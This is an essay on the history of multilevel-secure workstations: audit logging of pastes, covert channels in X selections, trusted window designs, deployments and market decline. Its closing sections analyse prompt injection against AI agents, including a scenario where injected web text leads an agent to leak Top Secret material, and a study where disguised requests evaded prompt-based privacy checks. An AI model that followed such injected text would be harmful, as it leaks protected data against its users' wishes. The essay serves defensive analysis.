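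The File Manager's record of copying a file was more useful than the basic record of a paste, because it included the names and labels of both the original and the copy. An investigator could learn from the paste record who had moved something and when, but not what had moved or both of the labels involved. The log could also record the name of an authorization that was used, which might show whether a paste had been a downgrade. The X server, the program that draws the windows, had its own records of requests for a selection. According to Oracle, these identified the program involved but left out the content.

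The audit log included the transferred text only if a site enabled this. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration* lists the optional settings windata_down, which adds downgraded data to the log, and windata_up, which adds upgraded data. According to Oracle, a field in the log format held the data moved between windows as plain bytes, along with their length and type. A later Oracle manual prints a sample entry for a paste of the word "halogen".

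The machine in Oracle's example has none of the optional settings turned on. For the later system, Sun Microsystems' *auditconfig* (2015) states that the log leaves out both kinds of data by default, though according to Oracle, administrators could turn both on.

Logging the pasted text put extracts from the most sensitive documents on the machine into the log, which may be one reason Trusted Solaris kept its audit files at ADMIN_HIGH, the highest label on the system. Long pastes also filled the disk faster, and by default the later system suspended programs when it ran out of room for audit records. Sites could log pastes without logging everything else, because administrators turned on auditing by class of event, and in Oracle's default list the Selection Manager's transfer is the only event in its class.

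On at least one CMW, logging the pasted text was a condition of approval. The evidence is a January 2009 discussion on the mailing list for Linux's audit software, about the maximum length of a log message. Somebody had evidently been told to log the contents of a paste, and Casey Schaufler, who knew the security evaluations of Silicon Graphics' Trusted Irix, found this peculiar. Lenny Bruzenak compared it to the trusted copy and paste on Hewlett-Packard's CMW. Schaufler answered that it had to be "a CMW thing", because moving data from a Secret window to a Top Secret window is in principle no different from moving it between files, where nobody logs the data.

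Hoeft (2009) replied in *user message limits* that the requirement to log the entire cut buffer (everything the user had copied) applied only to downgrades, which the machine allowed only for text. He recalls that the developers had to log the text to get approval to offer downgrades at all. He does not name the product, but it was probably Hewlett-Packard's, given Bruzenak's comment. This is one developer's memory of events that were probably more than ten years old, but he writes as someone who was involved, and the details are specific.

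Schaufler's comparison with files works well for his own example, an upgrade, but less well for downgrades. A downgraded file still exists under its new label, where an investigator can open it, but a pasted sentence becomes part of another document, where the user can reword or delete it. The log may then hold the only copy of what crossed. The restriction to text makes sense because a reviewer can read a logged paragraph but could easily miss data hidden in the pixels of a picture. Sun seems to have allowed more than text, because its dialog identified the type of data and offered a hexadecimal view, and neither would be much use if every transfer were plain text.

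Hoeft calls the requirement "derived", which suggests that the evaluators inferred it from something more general. If so, the DIA's evaluation criteria, which Sun Microsystems lists as document DDS-2600-6243-91 of November 1991, may contain no clause about logging pasted text. Trusted Solaris, where this logging is an option that is off by default, fits either reading, because an explicit clause might have required only that a machine be able to log the text. Schaufler took Hoeft's answer as confirmation of an older complaint, that the CMW specification in several places came close to requiring things that it also forbade. He gives no examples, so it is hard to tell whether he meant to include the rule about pasted text.

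Even a log with the full pasted text identifies only the account that made the paste. If a hostile program could forge the user's mouse clicks, its pastes would leave the same record as the user's own.

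## Proving that a person made the copy

On an ordinary Unix workstation, a program could easily forge the user's mouse clicks. Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance examined the standard X server for the US National Security Agency in *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (2003) and found that any program connected to it could fabricate keyboard and mouse input for another program, or draw in that program's window. A CMW that let users paste into windows with lower labels therefore had to make sure that a person had asked for the paste.

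### Why users could retype but not paste

In March 1991 programmers on the Usenet newsgroup comp.unix.internals argued about whether the restrictions on pasting made sense. John Haugh, like Van Vleck, pointed out that users can retype what they have read in a higher window. Desk blotters and notepads have no labels, so at some point an agency has to trust the people it has cleared. Haugh called a ban on pasting a "completely arbitrary restriction" if the user has the authority to downgrade. But he added that agencies shouldn't grant that authority freely, so the ban might have some justification.

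Margolin (1991), in *Unix security additions*, replied that the no-write-down rule exists because an agency may trust its people but not their software. In many window systems, programs could simulate the user's actions, so if an analyst could paste Top Secret text by hand into a window with a lower label, a Trojan horse could do the same without the analyst noticing.

This is a good answer to Haugh, but the same argument applies to typing. On a standard X server, a Trojan horse could forge keystrokes to retype a document into a window with a lower label, so banning the paste command helps only if the machine also blocks forged input.

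Ranum (1991), then at Digital, had passed on another explanation in the same *Unix security additions* discussion, which was that the ban limits how fast anyone can steal information. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 90,000-word document takes more than 37 hours, while pasting it takes seconds. Ranum also expected the logs to record that the user had both documents open, which would help in a prosecution. Unlike Margolin's argument, which concerns honest people with hostile software, Ranum's is mainly about dishonest people.

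Margolin thought an agency might relax the ban if pasting used a trusted path, a channel between user and system that ordinary programs cannot imitate or intercept. He expected this to bring much of the window system into the trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which a machine's security depends, and he disliked that. He also warned that the logs would be hard to follow, because a cut buffer doesn't usually record which document the text came from. CMWs took roughly this route, and later designers became very concerned about how much code had to be trusted.

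### What passes between two programs during a paste

The X Window System made a trusted path hard to build because the two programs arrange the transfer between themselves. In an ordinary paste:

1. The user highlights some text, and the source program informs the X server that it owns the selection. It does not send the text yet.
2. The user pastes, and the receiving program asks for the selection. Its request names a format, one of its own windows, and a property on that window (a named slot that can hold data).
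3. The server forwards the request to the source program, with the identifiers of the window and the property.
4. The source program writes the text into the property and announces that it is ready.
5. The receiving program reads the text and deletes the property, and the server can notify the source program of the deletion.

*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) points out that the server cannot determine whether the user did anything to authorize a program's request for the selection. A program can make this request at any time, and some legitimate programs do, such as clipboard managers that save everything the user copies.

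Suppose the source program runs at Secret and the receiving program at Top Secret HARBOR. The request then travels down, as in any upgrade, and so does the deletion notice. The receiving program can choose any name for the property, so if a Trojan horse in that program and an accomplice at Secret share a list of 256 names, each request can carry one byte of a HARBOR document. A page of 3,000 characters takes 3,000 requests, and the Trojan horse can send them without waiting for the user to paste.

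Even ownership of the selection can carry a signal. A Trojan horse at HARBOR could claim the selection to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0, while a Secret program repeatedly queries the server for the selection's owner.

Stopping programs from writing properties on each other's windows would solve the problem, but Kilpatrick and colleagues note that it would also stop pasting between them, because step 4 requires this kind of write. A system that blocks these writes but still allows pasting needs a trusted program between the two windows.

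### IBM's dummy windows

In 1994 IBM applied for a patent on such a program. Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues (1996), in *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system*, describe a Selection Manager that stops the lower program from learning anything about the higher one's windows. When the HARBOR program asks for text from the Secret program, the transfer goes as follows:

1. The X server diverts the request to the Selection Manager, which compares the labels and asks the user to confirm.
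2. The Selection Manager creates a dummy window with the Secret program's label, and a property on it.
3. It sends the Secret program a standard request that names the dummy window and property instead of the real ones.
4. The Secret program writes the text there.
5. The Selection Manager takes ownership of the text, so the Secret program can no longer change it, and lets the user inspect it.
6. It moves the text to the HARBOR program's real window.

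The HARBOR program can still choose any property name, but the name never reaches the Secret program. IBM's server also hides a selection's owner from any program at a lower level by reporting that there is none. Ordinary programs need no changes, because the request in step 3 has the usual form.

Taking ownership in step 5 prevents a different attack, in which a hostile source program offers harmless text for approval and substitutes a secret before the transfer. Carson and colleagues write that SecureWare's CMW, which was already on the market, let programs change the data after approval or receive it before approval. Their description may be harsh, because IBM was a competitor and had to show that its invention improved on existing products. But any design that leaves the data under the source program's control during approval would allow the substitution.

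According to IBM's patent, the DIA's requirements let any user upgrade text but only privileged users downgrade it, as long as the user was aware of any change of label. If that is right, Sun's separate authorization for upgrades went further than the DIA required. IBM also states that under the CMW requirements the machine must include the pasted data in the audit record of a downgrade, which supports Hoeft's recollection. IBM's Selection Manager releases the text only after receiving confirmation that the audit program has stored a copy.

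Dummy windows leave some channels open. The standard request still specifies a format for the text, and the Selection Manager forwards the notice that the receiving program has read and deleted it. A Trojan horse at HARBOR could therefore signal by choosing a particular format or delaying the deletion. With eight formats to choose from, it could send three bits per paste. The user has to approve each transfer between levels before the request goes down, so sending a page of 3,000 characters would take 8,000 approved pastes. An administrator could remove this limit by switching off the confirmations.

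The design also depends on programs following the usual steps, which the GNOME terminal did not always do in Toth's 2007 tests. After talking to other people, he suspected that these cases were only "the tip of the iceberg". Kilpatrick and colleagues mention that desktop environments such as GNOME also expected programs to communicate by routes that bypass the X server, and therefore any Selection Manager attached to it.

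### Reducing the code that has to be trusted

A Selection Manager is only as trustworthy as the X server that sends it requests. A hostile program that takes over the server can bypass the Selection Manager. An ordinary X server was a large program written without security in mind, so Margolin disliked having to trust it.

TRW, an American defense contractor, tried to avoid trusting the X server at all. Its prototype, Trusted X or TX, ran a separate, untrusted X server for each sensitivity level in use and enclosed these servers in a relatively small amount of trusted code (Epstein, McHugh and colleagues, 1993). A Trojan horse at HARBOR might take over the HARBOR server, but a different server runs the Secret windows. Only the trusted code connects the levels, and if it follows the Bell-LaPadula rules without exceptions, it can copy text to a higher level but never to a lower one.

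The team designed TX to meet the architectural requirements of class B3 in the Orange Book, two classes above B1, which SecureWare was seeking. B3 requires trusted code simple enough for evaluators to analyze thoroughly, and the prototype showed that a window system could be built that way. It did not show that analysts, who had to pass findings to readers with lower clearances, would have accepted a strict ban on downward pastes.

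Shapiro and colleagues went further and abandoned X. Their window system for EROS, an experimental operating system, lets programs communicate only when the system can trace the communication to an action by the user. They criticize the CMW work for giving almost no attention to hostile programs within a single level. The criticism seems fair for IBM's design, which by default approved any request between windows at the same level and did not log it. A Trojan horse at HARBOR could therefore collect whatever the analyst copied in any other HARBOR window with the same compartments.

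Tracing a keyboard paste to a person is simple, because the window system receives the keystroke and recognizes Control-V as the paste command. A menu click is harder to trace. The window system has no record of where a program has drawn the word "Paste", so a hostile program could report any click as a request to paste. EROS therefore requires the program to cover its paste button with a special transparent window. When the pointer enters this window, the window system shows a distinctive cursor, and it accepts a click only if that cursor has been visible for a minimum time. This prevents a program from capturing a click by sliding the transparent window under the pointer at the last moment.

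EROS also changes the negotiation over formats. The source program writes its data once, in its own format, and the system freezes the data. The receiving program gets the frozen data along with a converter, a small program that can translate the data into other formats but cannot communicate with the outside. The receiving program sends its format requests to the converter, so they never travel down to the source. The version that the paper describes still had a small leak, because the source program could detect when the receiving program released the memory. The designers planned to fix this by transferring ownership of the memory at the time of the paste.

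The EROS window system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, which the designers estimate is between 2% and 5% of the size of X11. They also say it is a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems such as TX, but the only figure they give for TX is a target of 30,000 lines, which would make EROS's system about a seventh the size. It is also smaller partly because it leaves most drawing to the programs and has no networking or authentication. The system was designed to allow label checks, but the function meant to compare two labels approved every request. The designers thought the code was small enough for a high-assurance evaluation, but they do not report one.

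A traceable click shows that the user acted while a paste cursor was on the screen, but not that the pasted text was what the user had highlighted, because the source program still supplies the data. The CMW's confirmation dialog let a careful user read what was about to move, but it was weaker evidence that a person had acted if programs could forge the click on OK. To establish both facts, a system would need the traceable click and a trusted display of the text.

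### When a model does the copying

When an AI agent copies text, there may be no click to show that a person made the copy. The person acts once, by giving the agent a task, before anyone knows which files it will open or what it will write. The agent then does the reading, selecting and writing that the analyst used to do. A program on a CMW that moved text without being asked was misbehaving, but an agent may do so as part of its assigned task.

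Some agents operate ordinary desktop programs by generating clicks and keystrokes, which brings back the original problem of telling a program's input from a person's. *Securing X*, an undated set of slides by the X developer Packard, proposes disabling the extensions that let programs synthesize input, and notes that this breaks software that types or clicks for disabled users. It would also break these agents. EROS suggests a better solution, because its window system receives input from the physical mouse and keyboard through a separate interface. A machine built that way could let an agent click on most things and still require a physical click for a downgrade.

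Margolin's rule was to trust the person and not the program. The agent is a program, so by that rule it should not inherit its user's authority to downgrade. A model's behavior also depends on the text in its context window, much of which other people write. This weakens the argument, which an agency might make, that a model makes judgments as a person does and could earn something like a clearance by passing enough tests.

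In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a document or web page, hoping that a model will follow them as if they came from its user. Suppose an agent working at Top Secret HARBOR opens an Unclassified web page with such instructions, and then puts HARBOR material into a summary for Secret readers. This has the same effect as a Trojan horse. The Bell-LaPadula rules permit the agent to open the page, and the harm occurs when it writes the summary.

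Injected text closely resembles a Trojan horse, but there are two differences. Code does the same thing every time it runs, whereas a model may ignore the injected text. But an attacker has to get a Trojan horse installed, and an agency can restrict which programs go on its machines. The agency can hardly stop an analyst's agent from reading outside documents, because the agent is there to read them.

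### Checks outside the model

One way to protect an agent is to instruct the model to check every disclosure. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, using personal assistants that hold private records and exchange messages with outsiders. One defense was a detailed prompt that told the model to verify who was asking, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for an authentic reply. With this prompt, the assistants leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks its developers had prepared for, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks.

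None of the new attacks used prompt injection. The attackers disguised requests for private information as ordinary tasks, so the model did not classify them as such requests and never started the checks. This is more like deceiving a clerk than planting a Trojan horse, and a cleared person might have been fooled too. But the attacks exposed a weakness in the design, which let the model decide whether the rule applied based on text the attacker had written. A CMW would have had the same weakness if it had let the text editor decide whether a paste was a downgrade.

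FlowSeal, the defense that Shim and colleagues propose, puts the decision in ordinary code between the model and its tools. The code intercepts every call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model classifies the call as sensitive. Private records get their labels from their origin, not from the model, and the code also classifies the destination. In the tests, the agent with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks, against 75.9% with the best of the other defenses. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leakage from one of the new attacks was 34.7% under an earlier defense and zero under FlowSeal.

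FlowSeal's interceptor does much the same job as the Selection Manager, but with less information. The Selection Manager could identify the window a passage came from. The interceptor receives text that the model has composed, perhaps from a dozen files, and must determine its label another way. FlowSeal therefore still uses a model for part of the decision. When necessary, its code calls a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. This second model is not given the agent's conversation, which keeps the attacker's messages away from it. However, it must still read the agent's output, which the attacker can influence.

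We learn little from the tests about prompt injection, the closest counterpart of the Trojan horse, because Shim and colleagues leave it out of scope. They point to other tools for it and to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has one sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier. That is a large improvement, but a defense against hostile software has to work against an attacker who keeps trying. Shim and colleagues also write that an injected instruction could make an agent reveal information without invoking the defense. This is hard to reconcile with an interceptor that covers every write and share call. Such an interceptor should check the calls an injected instruction causes as it checks any others, so if some route avoids it, that route is the first thing to fix.

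A rule that covers every write must also cover some actions that look like reads. When an agent that has opened a HARBOR file searches the public web, its query goes down to an Unclassified system, just as the request in an X paste goes down to the source program. A query for a particular ship and date may reveal what the HARBOR report is about. A dummy window can't prevent this, because the search engine needs the words of the query. It would be better to do as the EROS converter does and bring the material up before querying it. An agency could keep a copy of the public source at the HARBOR level for the agent to search, though the copy would always be somewhat out of date.

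## What people did with these workstations

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people pasted text between labels on a CMW, or of how often a paste lowered a label. There also seem to be no public inspection reports or detailed analysts' accounts of the subject. The published figures are for sales and installations, and most come from vendors and program managers. They show who bought the machines and for what purpose, but are only indirect evidence of how people used them.

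### The nearest measurements

Agencies that audited transfers between windows had a record of each paste and could have counted them, but any totals have stayed inside the agencies. In the 2000s, researchers also recorded intelligence analysts at work with a system called the Glass Box, which logged copying and pasting among much else. *Glass Box* (Cowley, Haack and colleagues, 2006) reports more than 100 gigabytes of data from eight staff-years of analysts' work. The researchers were studying how analysts find and write up information, and the project seems to have produced no count of pastes between classification levels.

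*In Search of Perfect Users* (2018) is the closest measured study. Issa, Murray and Ernst tested 21 university students on the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a later device that shows windows from separate security domains on one screen, with a colored border for each domain. The students watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video, then worked through 11 tasks with a dummy Facebook account, whose password and contents they had to keep in the private domain.

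The tasks gave the students two chances to leak information. First, a game in the public domain offered an optional Facebook login. Later, the students had to type a secret four-digit code into "a Notepad document" without being told which one. Using the public document was insecure but easier, because it was already open.

Nineteen of the 21 students chose correctly both times. One got only the second choice wrong. The other got both wrong, but a researcher had mistakenly told that student that the public login window was the right one. About 10% of the students therefore made an error, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Issa and colleagues think the rate they observed would probably be too high where security is critical.

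The students typed the code, so the study doesn't show whether people read a confirmation dialog before pasting. They also had no clearances, and the tasks took about ten minutes. An analyst who has worked across labels for years may be more careful than a student, or may have stopped noticing the borders.

### The market in 1996

The fullest account of who bought CMWs is the Nextgov survey of September 1996, which describes the design as "orphaned" by the DIA but still on sale. Joe Alexander, who managed Trusted Solaris for Sun's federal business, called the worldwide market "small", at about $100 million, with possible growth of 10% the next year. The survey also gives some numbers for particular customers:

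| Customer or seller | Machines in use or sold | Further orders and hopes |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Global Decision Support System (GDSS) | 350 to 400 | None given |
| F-22 fighter, maintenance and repair | 100 | Up to 2,500 |
| Defense Message System, certificate workstations | 57 | 50 about to go out, 600 on order, perhaps 5,000 in all |
| Hewlett-Packard, all customers | "In the hundreds" | None given |

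The first three rows add up to between 507 and 557 machines, which is hard to reconcile with a $100 million market. Sun charged $995 a copy and claimed to undercut its rivals by as much as $2,000, so $100 million would buy at least 33,000 licenses. Either most of the money went on hardware, services and unlisted installations, or Alexander's estimate was too high. The table is far from complete, since it has no totals for Sun or Digital.

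The installation figures are more reliable than the forecasts, because customers could have contradicted false installation figures, while the forecasts came from people with products to sell. Ralph Le Blanc, whose company BBN developed the certificate workstations, estimated the potential market across the Defense Department at up to 10,000 units when 57 were active.

Other vendors were more pessimistic. IBM supported its CMW only in Europe, and its marketing specialist Al Miller said the market was not "destined for a big future". Bob Perks of CyberGuard, which traced its origins to Harris, called the CMW "a proprietary one-off solution". Perks was promoting a rival product with a B1 rating, so his opinion deserves as much skepticism as Le Blanc's.

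The survey contains one complaint about pasting. Jess Worthington, a marketing manager at the database company Informix, said that CMWs had "a lot of baggage", such as the requirement to save and audit cuts and pastes between windows, and that this had produced some "very slow and bulky" systems. Worthington gave no measurements and did not name the systems.

Logging pasted text can hardly have slowed a machine much by itself. If an analyst pasted 200 passages of 1,000 characters in a day, the text would add only about 200 kilobytes to the log. The machine also had to check labels and record other events, which probably took more time. Hewlett-Packard was about to add support for multiple processors to improve performance, so the machines probably were slow, even if pasting was a small part of the reason.

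### Desktops, servers and guards

Many of the customers in the Nextgov survey didn't need to paste between windows. They bought a CMW for an operating system that labeled data and kept levels apart.

| Use | Would a person paste between labels? |
|---|---|
| Trusted workstation for the Army's All-Source Analysis System | Probably, since intelligence staff combined sources there |
| GDSS, the main command system of the Air Mobility Command | Possibly |
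| Air traffic control pilot, with Microsoft Office and other windows at different levels | Possibly |
| F-22 maintenance and repair | Unclear |
| Certificate workstations, which created keys and signed digital credentials | Little or no need |
| Defense Logistics Agency servers for classified procurement | Little or no need |
| Hewlett-Packard's firewall, and its Virtual Vault software at two banks | No |

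The right-hand column is inferred from what each system was for, because the survey does not describe users' daily work. Even on the desktops, pasting may not have been the main appeal. Mike Buchko, who ran the government group at the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), said that GDSS wanted to run Windows 3.1 programs inside a secure window system. He also promoted logging in at several levels at once, so that users did not have to log in again each time they changed level.

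Mike Burgoon's company, Trusted Computer Solutions (TCS), built software on top of CMWs. He praised servers that accepted connections from networks at different levels, which let users fetch information instead of waiting for someone to send it. SRI, a research institute, used a CMW for SeaView, its multilevel database project. According to Neumann, SRI had planned to run the database on a more rigorously designed security kernel, but turned to a CMW when the kernel was not ready in time.

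Desktops still made up most of the machines in the installed counts. The 57 certificate workstations were about a tenth of the machines in the three programs, and GDSS alone had at least six times as many. Firm orders, however, favored certificate machines, with 600 due that fiscal year. The survey is therefore good evidence of demand for labels on special-purpose machines and for access to several levels from one desk, but weak evidence that many people wanted to move text between those levels.

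Guards met some of that need without a person pasting anything. A guard is a machine between two networks that controls which data may cross. In 1996 the Navy's Radiant Mercury guard ran on another secure Hewlett-Packard system, and a move to the CMW was planned. *Muli-Level Security* (Zellmer, 2003), a paper written for a security certification, describes how Radiant Mercury removed sensitive parts of formatted files and downgraded the files by rules that an operator could change. This method suits a message with a fixed field for a ship's position better than an analyst's paragraph, where the sensitive fact could be anywhere.

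### Ten thousand analysts on thin clients

The largest known deployment came a decade after the survey. The DoDIIS (Department of Defense Intelligence Information Systems) Trusted Workstation gave analysts a thin client, a desktop terminal that leaves nearly all the computing to a server. According to *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006), 10,000 people were using Sun's thin clients with Trusted Solaris, the direct successor of Sun's CMW, and 8,000 more were to follow by late 2008. The article's only named source is Ryan Durante, the program's manager, but the program had a record of the number installed.

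The Air Force notice *DoDIIS Trusted Workstation Version 3.2 Installed at Multiple Sites* (AFRL, 2006) confirms that the system reached working intelligence sites. It lists the multinational force in Baghdad, the US Transportation Command, the Marine Corps' intelligence center at Quantico, an office of the Secretary of Defense and a site in Korea. The project's start date is less clear. FedTech (2009) dates it to a 2005 contract with TCS, which leaves little time to reach 10,000 users by May 2006. Perhaps the contract covered a new phase of an existing program.

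Durante wanted to cut costs. As late as 2004, some analysts needed as many as 11 networks, each with its own servers and leased lines to sites around the world. The program connected each thin client to a trusted server with physical links to the different networks. It was also consolidating servers from about 900 sites into five regional centers. Durante reported "phenomenal cost savings" but gave Chen no amount, and said much of the saving was indirect, from areas like power and administration.

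The thin clients also changed what the trusted machine did. Analysts could use Trusted Solaris to display a Windows desktop running on an ordinary server. If each desktop belonged to one network, most copying took place inside a single Windows session and did not involve the Selection Manager. Only a paste from one network's session to another's would have involved a change of label. This follows from the layout. Neither Chen nor the Air Force notice discusses pasting, and both describe the benefit as access to several networks from one desk.

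Even this program did not put everything on one labeled system. In an undated article in Network Computing, Durante says data sharing with allies was "not done very well at this point". The intelligence system typically kept a separate network for each ally, although the label format had been able to mark releasability by country since the early 1990s.

### Trusted Extensions after the desktop

Sun replaced Trusted Solaris with Trusted Extensions, which began as an add-on to ordinary Solaris in 2006 and became a standard part of it in 2008. Trusted Extensions gave each label its own zone, an isolated environment with its own programs and files that shares the underlying operating system with other zones. Oracle calls this the main architectural innovation and says that Sun also rewrote older features such as privileges and networking.

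A Secret editor and a Top Secret editor now ran in different zones, but an analyst could still see both on one screen. According to Oracle's user's guide, data could move between them only if the site's policy allowed the transfer, the zone permitted relabeling, and the user had the authorization. Trusted Solaris already offered single-label workspaces for people who had no need to move data. Sun Microsystems recommended these to them as "very convenient," so it evidently expected some users to keep their levels apart even on a multilevel desktop.

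Oracle removed the multilevel desktop in Solaris 11.4, released in 2018, but kept Trusted Extensions itself. Oracle says it still supports labeled zones and labels on files and processes, and it does not list them among the features that future updates may remove. The current manual, *Trusted Extensions Configuration and Administration* (2020), is for administrators of "one or more servers".

The DIA's format for writing labels has outlasted the desktop too. Oracle still uses it in Trusted Extensions and has extended it to standard Solaris (Oracle, 2020). Trusted Extensions enforces the labels more strictly, because it stops programs from writing data to a lower label, which standard Solaris allows.

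Dynamic Systems, a small company, now sells a replacement for the missing desktop. According to its *History of Trusted Extensions Desktop (TED)*, Sun's old desktop depended on GNOME 2, which the GNOME developers had stopped supporting by 2015. Oracle's engineers saw no obvious way to rebuild the trusted version on GNOME 3, so they removed it from the source code that year. In 2019 Dynamic Systems hired Glenn Faden, the original architect of Trusted Solaris and Trusted Extensions, to reconstruct it for customers who still relied on it. His version includes the Selection Manager.

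This is the vendor's account, but it gives specific dates and software, and Oracle's notices also report the removal. Dynamic Systems' *Trusted Extension Desktop (TED)* markets the product as a way to see several classification levels on one desktop. Neither page gives the number of customers. Some organizations, perhaps only a handful, evidently needed the old desktop enough to pay for it.

### One level per machine, several on the screen

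Most classified work now runs on ordinary computers that each handle one level, and each level has its own network. People who need more than one level use several computers, often with a secure switch between them, or a thin client that displays several networks at once.

The thin clients kept the CMW's single screen but usually separated viewing data from moving it. At the Center for Army Analysis, for example, a thin client gave access to four networks, and authorized analysts used a separate gateway for transfers, according to a Forcepoint case study. Zellmer describes an earlier version of that gateway, sold by TCS and built on Trusted Solaris. Users on the lower network put files in a shared folder. A program on the gateway detected each new file, scanned it for viruses if necessary, and passed it to the higher network. The higher network's server could read the folder but not write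 to it.

That version moved files only upward. Zellmer describes a guard for email in both directions that could check the sender, the recipient, the digital signature and a classification written in the message. Messages took an average of 52 seconds to get through with all the filters off and about 80 seconds, or 53% longer, with them on. A CMW user could have finished a short paste in less time, but the guard didn't need a person to wait while it worked.

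Forcepoint's *Increasing Security and Reducing Costs Through the Single Information Environment* describes a program at Australia's Department of Defence with roughly 100,000 users, of whom only 15% needed the Secret and Restricted networks simultaneously. That is about 15,000 people, still a large market for a specialized desktop. The figure comes from a vendor's case study on a site that republishes such material, so it is a rough guide at best. It may also include people who needed to see both networks but never to copy anything between them.

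### Workarounds

Several stories about how people got around the labels are common, but the evidence for them varies:

| Workaround | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Retyping text from a higher window | Van Vleck and Haugh argue that people could do it; no documented case |
| Working at the highest label | Documented in a related form on Dockmaster, a Multics system |
| Carrying disks between networks | A general practice according to Zellmer, who gives no particular case |
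| Changing the local rules | Documented on Dockmaster |

Dockmaster, a Multics system run by the National Security Agency (NSA), had the kind of labels that CMWs later used. In Neumann, Van Vleck recalls that the NSA's attempts to use them led to local rule changes that were "probably 'illegal'". The site created a category called *extend_high*, which included all the others, and altered the discussion program so that people could read any forum whose label their own label dominated. Someone working with *extend_high* could then follow discussions in many categories without changing level, as long as the ordinary access lists allowed it.

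This is good evidence that the labels were inconvenient, because it came from an agency that understood the rules and had good reason to follow them. But it doesn't apply to CMWs, because their users could open windows at several levels at once. Van Vleck writes that he helped implement the Multics labels but never used a system with them turned on, and he suggests interviewing people who did.

Woodward had recommended working at the highest label on a CMW, so the practice was hardly a workaround. After Sun removed the information label, analysts who worked this way had less help choosing a lower label for the finished report. No public record shows how many analysts worked at the highest label.

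The most plausible of the undocumented stories is that people carried disks by hand. Zellmer mentions "sneaker net" as one of the traditional ways to connect networks that have no wire between them. People with no approved connection would have had few other ways to move a large file. Many of these transfers may have been official procedure rather than workarounds.

### Why the market stayed small

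People who built or sold these systems disagree about why the systems declined. Most of them explain why multilevel computers in general failed, and the CMW was a relatively modest example of those.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Rick Smith, Van Vleck | Years of work on secure systems |
| Slow or uncertain evaluation | Perks of CyberGuard | Talks with programs reconsidering CMWs |
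| Missing applications | Implied by Buchko and Durante | What their customers wanted to run |
| Friction from labels | Steve Lipner, Smith, Worthington | Experience with earlier systems, and customers' needs |
| Cheap computers and networks | Lipner | A canceled product at Digital |

Perks said that some major programs were reconsidering CMWs because of doubts that vendors would commit to evaluation and that the products would pass before the programs' deadlines. Nextgov supports the point about delays. Hewlett-Packard did not expect to finish its evaluation until the fall of 1997, SCO had withdrawn one version and not yet submitted the next, and Sun was still in evaluation when the arrangements for CMWs changed. These evaluation problems explain the trouble of 1996 better than what followed, since 10,000 analysts were using Trusted Solaris ten years later.

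In Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, Smith blames the cost partly on government evaluations and partly on covert channels. He writes that attempts to block these channels made operating systems very expensive, hard to use and often slow. This applies more to systems built for the highest ratings than to CMWs, which aimed for lower ones. Sun's CMW licenses cost far less than the separate networks that Durante wanted to consolidate.

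A lack of applications is a more convincing problem for the desktop. GDSS bought CMWs to run Windows programs, and Durante told Chen that Microsoft was "still the primary desktop" while his team experimented with Unix. The thin clients solved this by leaving Windows on its own servers, which also removed much of the reason to run an analyst's programs on the labeled system.

According to the argument from friction, the labels obstruct information in the direction it most needs to move. In Smith's example of a military strike, intelligence staff find a target and tell the mission planners, who tell the combat units, who tell their support crews, and each group tends to work at a lower classification than the one before. The rules make it easy to send information up that chain and hard to send it down. A CMW allowed exceptions one paste at a time, which may be tolerable for an analyst who writes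 one report a day but would be too slow for a steady stream of targets.

In Neumann's report, Lipner describes the same problem with email. In the Military Message Experiment, an early test of secure messaging, a user who wanted to send a less classified reply to a more classified message had to take extra steps to declassify it. Designers could make those steps easier, but only by trusting more code that could leak secrets. Steve Bellovin had a similar problem at AT&T about 25 years before the report, when he tried to build a multilevel system to protect sensitive company data. It needed guards "all over the place" to move things between levels, and he gave up because too many people would have had to write too many trusted modules.

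Small delays matter to people who repeat a task all day. Route Fifty's *DMS is facing revolt by its intended users* (1996) reports that the Defense Message System's intended users objected to its security steps. An anonymous military official who received at least 100 emails a day said that even a ten-second wait for each would be intolerable. Those waits would have added up to about 17 minutes a day. The complaint was about logging on and authentication, so it shows that military users resisted this kind of delay, but not that they resisted labels.

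Lipner adds that personal computers and network connections became so cheap that people no longer had to put up with the inconvenience. Commercial companies did not classify information as the government did, so vendors had no second market there. Lipner himself had canceled Digital's highly secure system, a different product from its CMW, for lack of buyers.

Cheap hardware is probably the strongest single explanation for the decline of the labeled desktop, but it didn't make separate networks cheap. Long after PCs had become cheap, the DoDIIS program moved thousands of analysts onto Trusted Solaris because separate worldwide networks, each with its own servers and staff, had become too expensive to run. Thin clients let an agency save on desks and server rooms while keeping each document on a system at one level, so the agency could get most of the benefit of a shared screen without asking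 analysts to merge anything.

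## What label a context window carries

An analyst with a thin client can view reports from several networks on one screen but has to combine them mentally. An AI agent that reads the same reports combines them in its context window, and anything it writes afterwards needs a label.

### AI on classified networks in late 2026

The US military runs commercial language models on both classified and unclassified systems. In September 2026, it was replacing Anthropic's models on the classified systems with other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that users of Palantir's Maven system had tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

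More is public about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing. According to Jamison (2026) in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, both ChatGPT and Grok hold Impact Level 5 accreditation, which covers controlled unclassified information. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, although in July a Pentagon task force had been training sailors to build them. Perhaps some users had tools that others lacked.

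Vincent writes that security levels differ between workspaces, but does not list the levels of the classified workspaces or name any system approved to hold several levels in one context window. The omission is weak evidence that no such system exists, because an agency has little reason to announce one.

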